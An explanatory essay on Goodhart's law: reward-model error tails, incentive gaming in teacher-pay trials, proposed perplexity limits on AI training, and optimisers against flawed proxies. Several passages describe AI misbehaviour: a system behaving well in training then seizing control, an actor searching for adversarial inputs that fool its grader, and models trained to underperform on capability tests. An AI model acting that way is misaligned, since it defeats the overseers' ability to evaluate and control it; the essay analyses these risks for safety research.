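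They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that a model producing it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from Llama, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a model could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in about 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. This is good evidence against a low-divergence exploit of the kind in the theorem, although no search can cover all possible sequences. The evidence concerns U, and it makes a light-tailed X plausible without establishing it.

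Aouad and colleagues provide indirect support. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and used that model's own score as the target. Gains in that score closely fitted a theory in which the optimiser uses noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a normal distribution.

Gui and colleagues studied selection itself using best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. In existing collections with 32 answers per prompt, they rarely found the highest-scoring answers to be worse than average, and every such case was in code generation. In their own test on maths problems, the clear failure came from a reward model that was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. When the questions were included, no reward model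 produced a statistically supported decline in accuracy.

A tail that looks light in tests may still be heavy beyond the range tested. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, a t-distributed error with 30 degrees of freedom caused no decline up to N = 512, although it is heavy-tailed by definition. More generally, a defect confined to the top millionth of scores has almost no effect until N approaches a million.

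*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts. But its scores have a fixed maximum, and "heavy" means that many answers score close to that maximum. This differs from the property in the theorems.

Optimisation can also create a heavy tail that doesn't appear in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences, including nonsense, that a reward model would score highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail and kept rising, while a second reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. Measurements on a base model's normal output are therefore weak evidence about a model that has trained against a reward model for a long time.

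### Errors that depend on the target

Most of these results assume the error is independent of the target, which is often implausible. For example, a judge who is easily persuaded will make the largest errors on proposals whose authors worked on persuasion instead of substance. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that real errors seem to violate the assumption.

Dependence between V and X is sometimes harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the two be jointly normal with any covariance, and found that V still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. The correlation between proxy and target fades among top scorers, which is the benign form of Goodhart's law. By the regression formula, selecting on a jointly normal proxy lowers the target only if the two are negatively correlated in the whole pool, and that correlation would be visible in ordinary data.

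Outside this case, even light-tailed errors can limit how far selection raises V. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every candidate had that error, a score of 10 would imply an expected V of 2, and higher scores would imply a higher expected V. With the error removed for extreme candidates, a score of 10 implies an expected V of only about 0.6, because mediocre candidates with large errors are far more common than candidates whose V is 10. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for ever higher scores as 0, but it should be 1, because a higher V between −1 and 1 still makes a very high score more likely. Either way, expected V stops improving because the proxy became more accurate for the best and worst candidates.

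Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for normal errors whose spread depends on V. As selection becomes stricter, V approaches whichever value has the widest errors. If bad candidates have the widest errors, the result can be worse than picking at random, as happened in their simulations. One proxy that failed there still had a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent.

When errors have heavy tails, selection can remove virtually all of the target's value. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target V has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur mainly when V is small. For a given V, the chance that the error exceeds x, for x above 1, is e^(−V(x^(b−1) − 1)), where a larger b makes large errors rarer overall. Above a high cutoff m, V averages about 1/m^(b−1). For m = 10 and b = 3 that is 0.01, a 99 per cent fall from its original average.

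A lighter tail makes this worse, with an average of 0.001 at b = 4. In this model, as large errors become rarer, they occur only at lower values of V. A lighter tail therefore doesn't help if the remaining large errors belong to the worst candidates.

If V has no minimum, there is no limit to the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V falls towards minus infinity, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. Only the thickness of the error's tail changes with V, and the tail is thickest where V is lowest. Checking the proxy's bias and variance at each level of V would therefore not reveal the problem.

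Some evidence suggests that dependence matters more than heavy tails for language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the score from a larger model that served as the target. That score shouldn't have fallen if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also have features that make them bad by the true standard, though they acknowledge that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

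## Choosing among candidates and changing them

Applicants prepare for an entrance exam when they know it is coming. Some study harder, which raises both their score (U) and their knowledge (V). Others cheat, or pay for coaching in exam technique, and raise little except their score. The correlation between U and V in past years doesn't predict which they will do, or what would happen to V if somebody raised U directly. To predict either, we need to know why U and V are correlated.

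### Three causal patterns

Suppose a school wants its pupils to know more science, and finds three proxies that each have a correlation of 0.6 with that knowledge. The first is a test score. Knowing more science raises the score, so the target causes the proxy. The second is hours of practice, which increase knowledge, so the proxy causes the target. The third is the number of science-fiction novels a pupil has read. The novels teach no science, but an interest in science leads pupils both to read them and to learn science, so the proxy and the target share a cause.

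With everything in standard deviations, and each e standing for unrelated influences, the three patterns are

target causes proxy: u = 0.6·v + 0.8·e
proxy causes target: v = 0.6·u + 0.8·e
common cause c: u = 0.77·c + 0.63·e₁ and v = 0.77·c + 0.63·e₂.

If all the quantities are normally distributed, the three patterns produce identical data on U and V. Selection therefore works equally well in all three, but how well raising the proxy works depends on the pattern.

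| Pattern | Proxy | Gain in V from keeping the top 1% on U | Gain in V from raising everybody's U by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target causes proxy | Test score | 1.60 | 0 |
| Proxy causes target | Hours of practice | 1.60 | 0.6 |
| Common cause | Novels read | 1.60 | 0 |

In the first pattern, a teacher who adds ten marks to every paper does not change what pupils know. The ranking also stays the same, so the university can still select by score. If the teacher adds marks to only some papers, selection gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant also consider interventions on a link between target and proxy. For example, knowledge determines what pupils write, and what they write determines the mark. If the answers leak and everybody copies them, nobody knows less science than before, but the marks no longer show who knows more.

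In the second pattern, raising the proxy raises the target, though the effect measured at a small scale may not hold at a large one. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. The effect also depends on people raising the cause itself rather than a record of it. A school that pays pupils for the hours in their practice logs may get longer logs instead of more practice. The log is an effect of practice, so inflating it helps no more than inflating a test score would.

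In the common-cause pattern, handing out novels does not raise V, but a teacher who raised every pupil's interest by one standard deviation would raise both U and V by 0.77. If the teacher instead brought all pupils to the same high level of interest, V would be higher on average, but the number of novels read would no longer indicate which pupils know more.

Changing the proxy in this pattern can even do harm. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of services such as food stamps and public housing. If poverty leads families both to use these services and to run into trouble, the score may identify at-risk families reasonably well. But a family that avoids food stamps to keep its score low has less to eat and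 is no safer.

### Gaming and improvement

People who want a better score usually can't set it directly. They choose how to spend their time, and some choices improve what the evaluator cares about while others only improve the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes testing want teachers to work more effectively, teach more and work harder, but teachers also respond by shifting time between topics, aligning lessons with the test, coaching and cheating.

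In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the agent being assessed divides a fixed budget of effort among activities. Each activity adds to one or more measures at a given rate, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the measures, not the effort, and combines them into an overall score. The agent divides its effort to maximise that score.

If a pupil is judged only by a test mark and wants to maximise it, they will spend all their time on whichever activity earns marks faster. Suppose the pupil has ten hours, and an hour of study adds 2 marks while an hour of memorising leaked answers adds 3. Ten hours of study would yield 20 marks, an even split 25, and ten hours of memorising 30, so the pupil doesn't study at all. Making the test count for more would not help, because it multiplies the value of both activities by the same amount. If the school guarded its papers better, so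 that an hour of memorising added only 1.5 marks, the pupil would study for all ten hours.

A second measure can make studying the efficient choice even when cheating remains the fastest way to raise each measure alone. Suppose the teacher also grades homework, and an hour of study adds 2 marks to both the test and the homework. An hour of copying homework from the internet adds 3 marks to the homework only. To replace an hour of study without losing marks on either, the pupil would need 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. The pupil's choice also depends on how the teacher weights the two marks. If the test counts for a share w of the grade, an hour of study is worth 2 marks, an hour of cheating on the test 3w and an hour of copying 3(1 − w), so the pupil studies as long as w is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80 per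 cent, an hour of cheating on it is worth 2.4 marks and the pupil stops studying.

No weighting works if cheating is easy enough. If both kinds of cheating earn 5 marks an hour, the pupil can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes left over.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this replacement test settles the matter in general. For any activity, consider all the mixes of activities that do at least as well as one hour of it on every measure, and let κ be the number of hours the cheapest such mix takes. κ is at most 1, because an hour of the activity itself always qualifies. Then

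- if κ is below 1, no scoring rule under which better measures never hurt can get the agent to spend any time on the activity;
- if κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the measures makes it optimal for the agent to spend all the time on it.

The first part holds because an agent who switched to the mix that takes less effort would lose nothing and have effort to spare. The second part is more surprising, because it means that complicated scoring rules can't encourage anything that a weighted sum can't. Whether an activity passes the test doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on how quickly returns diminish, although the right weights do.

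A teacher may be able to design a grading scheme that encourages either of two activities, but not one that encourages both. Suppose an hour of algebra practice adds 3 marks in algebra, an hour of geometry practice adds 3 in geometry, and an hour of learning general exam tricks adds 2 in each. The teacher can get pupils to practise algebra by counting only algebra marks, or geometry by counting only geometry marks. But an hour split evenly between the two adds 1.5 marks in each subject, and pupils can gain the same marks from 45 minutes of learning tricks. So no grading scheme will get them to practise both.

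The practical lesson is to combine measures that all rise with genuine improvement but that people would have to game separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a review site that ranks restaurants by both ratings and number of visitors. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both figures. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't think secrecy is a robust alternative, because decisions made with a scoring rule reveal information about it, and insiders learn it first.

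The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the exchange rates between activities, that these rates are the same for everyone, and that agents optimise perfectly. If some pupils find cheating easier than others do, they would need different weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes a related assumption by studying agents who may not fully understand the scoring rule or what affects what.

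### When a bonus draws effort away

Total effort is fixed in that model, but a bonus can also make people work harder, and the extra work may or may not make up for what they neglect. Holmström and Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). According to the summary in *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010), they found that a larger reward for measured outcomes can either raise or lower effort on unmeasured ones. It raises that effort if the two kinds are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, and lowers it if they are substitutes, meaning that they compete. Drilling old exam questions is a substitute for running an experiment because it takes up time the teacher could have spent on the experiment. But preparing better reading lessons may complement history teaching by making the same class easier to teach.

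Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, set out a simple version for schools. A teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ hours on drill. Leaving out chance,

V = f₁·t₁ + f₂·t₂ (what pupils learn)
U = g₁·t₁ + g₂·t₂ (what they score)
pay = salary + b·U.

The teacher dislikes long hours but also dislikes falling below a customary level of effort, and so does some work even when the bonus rate b is zero. The best bonus rate may be zero if good teaching and drill are substitutes, good teaching produces more learning (f₁ > f₂), and drill produces higher scores (g₂ > g₁).

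For example, suppose an hour of good teaching adds 3 units of learning (V) and 1 mark (U), and an hour of drill adds 1 unit of learning and 2 marks. Without a bonus, a teacher teaches well for six hours, so V is 18 and U is 6. A bonus leads the teacher to work eight hours, all on drill, so U rises to 16 and V falls to 8.

Either of two changes to this example would make the bonus help. If the teacher had worked only two hours a day, V would have started at 6, and even eight hours of drill would raise it. The other change is to make drill nearly as good as proper teaching. At 2.5 units of learning an hour, eight hours of drill would bring V to 20. Muralidharan and Sundararaman, drawing on the economist Derek Neal, argue that both conditions may hold in India. A national survey of primary schools there found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and less than half engaged in any teaching.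 Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that ordinary good teaching may not differ much from exam preparation.

### Two trials of paying teachers for test scores

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested this in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 100 schools to receive bonuses based on the whole school's results, 100 to receive bonuses based on the results of each teacher's own pupils, and 100 to receive none. In the first year, teachers received 500 rupees for each percentage point above five that average maths and language scores rose. A teacher whose bonus was based on a 15-point rise therefore earned an extra 5,000 rupees, when a typical salary was about 8,000 rupees a month.

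They designed the scheme to be hard to game. Every pupil's improvement counted towards the average, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on those just below a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils at home. Teams from outside the school ran the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers at a central location the same day.

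After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. The average difference, 0.22, would move a median pupil up 9 percentile points. It was 0.28 with individual bonuses and 0.15 with group bonuses. Two other sets of 100 schools received an extra teacher or a grant for materials instead, and their pupils scored only 0.08 or 0.09 higher, although both cost more than the bonuses.

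V probably rose as well as U. Pupils in bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. If teachers had taken time from these subjects to drill maths, pupils would have done worse in them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on "conceptual" questions, which tested familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, as well as on textbook-style ones. Teachers were present no more often than before, but they taught more, and more effectively, when they were there.

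The Kenyan trial by Glewwe and colleagues randomly assigned 50 of 100 primary schools to a prize scheme in 1998 and 1999. Upper-grade teachers could win goods such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary, if their school did well or improved on the district's exams. Pupils who missed an exam received a very low score.

In the second year, the score used to award the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools, the same as the average gain in India. But about two thirds of this came from more pupils sitting the exams. Schools could easily gain this way because a pupil who missed a multiple-choice paper was given a score of 15, while one who guessed could expect about 25. The share of pupils who sat the exams rose by 7 percentage points, but the number who dropped out of school did not change.

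Scores on the exams rose by about 0.14. On a separate test with no prizes attached, made up mostly of fill-in questions, the estimated effect was −0.02. Gains were larger on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in questions, which suggests that pupils had learned how to answer multiple-choice papers. Teachers ran more exam-preparation sessions, but their attendance didn't improve. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference from the comparison schools. A year after the prizes ended, the gain on the formula had disappeared.

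U rose about equally in both trials, while V seems to have risen in India and stayed about the same in Kenya. Neither trial found that pupils learned less than they would have without the scheme. But the Kenyan evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimates for the two exams are too imprecise to exclude equal effects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also point out that the benefits of almost all educational programmes fade after the programmes end.

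Low effort at the start can't explain the difference, since about 20 per cent of the Kenyan teachers were absent too. The tests are a more likely explanation. Most of the Kenyan exams were entirely multiple-choice, while in India less than half the questions were, and getting Kenyan pupils to sit the exams took less effort than teaching them more. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the same effort spent on gaming raised scores more in Kenya than in India. But the trials also differed in country, in the form of the reward and in how winners were chosen, so this remains a guess. Bonuses can also fail to change learning, as in two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, that Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite.

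### Limiting a proxy instead of rewarding it

A proxy can also be used to set limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers use *perplexity* as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better predictions bring it closer to 1. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not go beyond each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

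Here V is a model's capability, which the limit is meant to hold down for a while. U is *pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, and low values indicate high capability. The recent trend in loss gives some reason for urgency. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

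In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and limiting it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can add a great deal of capability without affecting the measured loss.

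According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan, for example, compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. These models predate any proposal for a limit, so no developer was trying to get around one. Under a limit, developers would still profit from more capable models, so they would have a reason to move effort to whatever raises capability without lowering loss. A limit on only the measured method would lead them to favour the unmeasured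 one, whereas Holmström and Milgrom's teacher neglects the unmeasured task because only the measured one earns a bonus.

Developers could move effort to reinforcement learning without breaking any rule, but they could also manipulate the measure itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives any word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would satisfy any limit, however capable it was. An auditor would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. Some cases are also unclear, such as a developer that trains its model to predict several tokens at a time and so no longer optimises for what the limit measures.

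The choice of tokens causes a similar problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one developer divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. A minimum of 0.70 would stop only the second developer, who could comply by switching to longer tokens. Measuring loss per character would remove this loophole, though not the others.

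Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit. They think it would slow progress compared with having no limit, that people would probably notice egregious gaming, and that developers could amend the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly if somebody lifted or broke it. Pachocki's wording also allows for other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues note that the proposal acknowledges the gap left by later training.

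Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the figures. A developer who used reinforcement learning to get around a limit on loss would then raise the capability score. The developer could try to hide this by training the model to do badly on capability tests, so the auditors would also have to look for abilities the model doesn't show.

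## Indifference to the target and hostility to it

People who exploit a proxy may be indifferent to its target or opposed to it. The Kenyan teachers who ran extra exam-preparation sessions wanted prizes and had no reason to want their pupils to know less. A developer who trains a model to do badly on capability tests so that it meets a capability limit is working against the target, because the limit is meant to keep capability low and the developer wants it high.

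An *indifferent maximiser* picks the option with the highest U and ignores V. An *adversary* picks the option with the lowest V among those with U at or above some high floor c. Its choice will satisfy anyone who checks only the proxy.

### Five candidates

Suppose there are five candidates, written as (proxy, target). The table gives each one's chance of being the pick under four ways of choosing.

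| Candidate | Random pick | Random pick with U ≥ 8 | Indifferent maximiser | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (10, 3) | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (8, 8) | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average target | 5 | 6.67 | 6 | 3 |

Across the pool, U and V have a correlation of 0.62, about the same as exam scores and knowledge in the university example. A cutoff at 8 raises the average V by a third, while an adversary choosing from the same candidates lowers it by 40 per cent. So whether U is a good proxy for V depends on who uses it to choose.

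The maximiser averages 6 because it breaks a tie at random. If (10, 3) scored 10.1 instead of 10, the maximiser would always choose it and get 3, the same as the adversary. If (10, 9) scored 10.1, the maximiser would get 9. The result also depends on how common the good options are. With eight more copies of (10, 9) in the pool, the maximiser averages 8.4, but the adversary still finds the one bad candidate and gets 3.

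A stricter floor can't make an adversary's choice worse when the pool is fixed, because it removes options without adding any. With a floor of 3 the adversary picks (3, 2), and with a floor of 8 or 10 it has to settle for a target of 3. Random selection doesn't have this property, since moving the cutoff from 8 to 10 lowers the average from 6.67 to 6. (All this assumes that a high proxy doesn't use up something the target needs. If it does, the maximiser and the adversary can end up choosing the same thing.)

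The literature, including Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, uses "adversarial" more loosely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) applies the term to any model that actively manipulates its proxy. Neither usage requires anyone to want a low V. Gao and colleagues, who optimised against small reward models, thought the models of that time were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

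A terrible outcome does not prove hostility to the target either. In the strong form of Goodhart's law, as Majka and El-Mhamdi define it, raising the cutoff on the proxy U is enough to drive the target V towards its minimum, which is the worst an adversary could do.

### Goodhart's curse

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for what happens when an indifferent agent maximises a flawed proxy, U, for a target, V. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, a powerful agent that neutrally optimises U will "implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". The entry contrasts this agent with an evil genie that knows what people want and looks for the worst outcome that technically grants the wish. The neutral agent looks only for very high values of U, and cases where U overestimates V are over-represented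 among them.

Selecting for a large excess of U over V does not necessarily mean selecting for a low V. In the pool of five, U exceeds V by 1.6 on average. For the maximiser's choice, the average excess is 4, so the curse applies even though average V has risen from 5 to 6. If a candidate (20, 12) is added, the maximiser always picks it, and it has both the largest excess and the highest V in the pool. An adversary that must keep U at 10 or above would still pick (10, 3).

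The curse can still be nearly as bad as hostility. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value out of ten. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are right on average, but the agent picks a bad action about 90 per cent of the time, because the highest estimate is usually one of the noisier ones. Its expected result is about −$17, compared with −$5 for a random pick and −$20 for the worst possible choice.

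If we swap the errors, so that the good actions have the noisy estimates, the same agent picks a good action about 99 per cent of the time. The agent favours actions with noisy estimates, so whether it helps or harms depends on which actions people have estimated badly.

Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. (Kwa and colleagues' theorems on heavy-tailed errors cover part of this.) It offers a clue with the example of an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. The most smiles come from covering everything in microscopic smiley faces, which involves no happiness. But an AI that maximised happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the possible number. The best outcome for V is thus above average on U even though the highest-scoring outcome on U is worthless on V, so finding that good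 outcomes score well is no evidence that the highest-scoring outcome is good.

Having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of V and keep learning may not solve the problem, because somebody has to specify what it should learn from, and that specification can also be wrong. In Arbital's example, the designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence and avoids drastic actions. Later it studies a brain in detail and correctly concludes that the definition favours giving everyone heroin. Protests then give it no more information about the quantity it is estimating, so it loses the uncertainty that had kept it from exploiting the flaw in the definition.

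### A second agent with its own goal

Sometimes the person optimising U wants V, but someone else causes the problem. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, a post its author later replaced with an updated version, describes a company that wants a working product (V) and rewards programmers for lines of code (U). One programmer wants to be paid for doing nothing (W), which conflicts with V because both need the programmer's time. The programmer writes a script that generates thousands of useless lines, so the company rewards idleness by selecting on U.

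The programmer needs U and W to go together only among the top scorers, since those are the only cases the company rewards. Suppose a firm has 1,000 programmers, and lines of code have a correlation of 0.60 with useful work. One programmer, whose useful work is three standard deviations below average, generates slightly more lines than anyone else and wins the annual prize for the most lines. The correlation across the firm falls only to about 0.58, so a routine check of the metric would show nothing wrong.

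This second agent is still not an adversary in the strict sense. The programmer lowers V only as far as that saves effort, and wouldn't spend an evening deleting colleagues' code, whereas a saboteur working for a competitor would. One way to tell them apart is whether the agent would give up anything of its own to lower V. If not, the company can fix the problem by making honest work the easier way to earn the reward, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. That won't stop the saboteur, who will look for another way to lower V.

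*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* applies the same pattern to an AI system that behaves well during training and seizes control later. V is always doing what people want, U is doing what they want while the system is too weak to take over, and W is whatever the system would do if it had the power. Scoring high on U is the system's best way to achieve W. This case requires a system that plans beyond its training, whereas the curse requires only a thorough search.

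### Searching every plan for the highest grade

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an AI should not be built to search for the plan that a grader rates highest. Suppose an *actor* proposes plans for making diamonds, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each will yield. With ten possible actions at each of fifty steps there are 10⁵⁰ plans, so nobody can check the grader on more than a tiny fraction. Some of those plans will get a high grade for reasons unrelated to diamonds. If the grader is a simulated person, a plan might contain text that confuses or manipulates them into giving an enormous number. Researchers call an input that fools a model like this an *adversarial input*. If even one such plan gets a higher grade than the best genuine plan, an actor that searches all the plans will choose an adversarial one.

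The actor in this argument values diamonds only as one way to get a good grade, and has no desire to reduce their number. But it does work against the grader's accuracy, because any mistake in its favour can raise its grade. Turner objects that the designers have then built a system whose parts work against each other, since the actor tries to fool a grader that is meant to resist being fooled.

Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other values hard work itself. Both study at first. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's judgement. She has a crush on the gym teacher, for instance, so he gets better ratings when he spends time near the teacher. The second child could find the same quirks but has no reason to look for them. The argument is about what an agent aims at once trained,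 so it doesn't rule out using a grader in training, provided the agent doesn't end up motivated by the grades.

The most serious of several objections raised in the discussion that followed is that the second child's values also have to be taught, and the teaching can go wrong. If his mother's lessons went slightly wrong, he might value difficulty instead of hard work, enrol in ever harder courses and get worse marks. Likewise, trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones may reward it, and so produce an AI that makes pictures. Turner replied that an agent with its own values tries to avoid mistakes about them, while one that is after grades seeks mistakes out. That is true of mistakes the agent would recognise. But an agent that values pictures of diamonds doesn't regard this as a mistake, and will pursue them as hard as the other agent pursues grades.

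Critics also pointed out that a grader only has to be good enough that the actor can't find its errors, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence. He conceded that a grader can't be fooled if it accepts only one plan, which its designers wrote out in advance. This rarely helps, because people usually want an AI to find plans they couldn't have written.

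If the grade is capped so that no plan can score above 1, some honest plans may reach the maximum, and the actor faces a tie like the one between (10, 9) and (10, 3). The outcome then depends on what share of the top-rated plans are good. Turner granted that some would be good but suspected that many others would not.

The argument seems right for an agent that searches every possible plan with a flawed grader. It is weaker as a prediction about agents that consider three or four plans, as people do, because the result then depends on how they came up with those plans.

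### When to assume an adversary

The simplest reason to assume an adversary is that somebody gains from a low V and can influence which options score well. Average-case evidence about the proxy is then nearly useless, because the harmful option can be arbitrarily rare.

Some of this pessimism is also warranted for an optimiser that trains against a grader, whatever the optimiser's goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helper" models, which assist in training or checking a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output directly supplies its training signal, or if the main system has become aware of its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's training has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the main system's internals, so a model that is a poor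 grader could still be a good inspector. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computing power it can use to find a weakness.

A third reason is ignorance combined with high stakes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't observe their proxies' extreme errors, and so can't tell in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. It concludes that they need a principled limit on optimisation pressure, and treats falling V as a plausible default. Not knowing the tail of the errors is a good reason to prepare for a bad one, but it isn't evidence that the tail is bad. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward models mostly suggested that it isn't.

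In ordinary selection, assuming the worst discards too much useful information. A university that assumed each exam score came from the worst student who could have earned it would learn nothing from the exam, and would give up a gain of 1.6 standard deviations in knowledge.

### A guarantee against any cost function

If an adversary can hide a flaw anywhere, no choice is safe. To get a guarantee, we need to assume that something is reasonably safe. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumed this of ordinary behaviour. Her *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random from the top fraction q. The random pick among the five candidates with U ≥ 8 is a quantilizer with q = 0.6.

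Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average cost under γ.

If one human action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times, while a maximiser might pick one every time. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses c after seeing q. Improving the bound requires lowering the weights. *When to use quantilization* points out that an adversary can defeat any strategy that puts much more weight on an action than the base distribution does, by placing all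 the loss on that action. This applies even to an agent that trades off reward against how unusual an action is, if it always chooses the same action.

Suppose U is normally distributed across ordinary actions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that it never understates V but overstates it by 0.1 on average. In the worst case, all the overstatement is in the top fraction.

| Fraction q | Average proxy | Largest average overstatement | Guaranteed average target |
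|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

A cautious designer would sample from roughly the top fifth. If the errors turned out to be harmless, with U too high by 0.1 for every action, that designer would get 1.30, about half the 2.57 they would get by sampling from the top 1 per cent.

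Quantilizing also limits originality. The inequality for Q(a) applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones, so at q = 0.01, a plan that people would think of once in a million times has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen. MIRI accepts that quantilizing reduces both the benefits and the risks of AI systems that are smarter than people.

The guarantee has other weaknesses. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when choices repeat. Two separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a harmful combination 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and six can make it a million times as likely. (If the harms simply add up, the factor stays at 10.)

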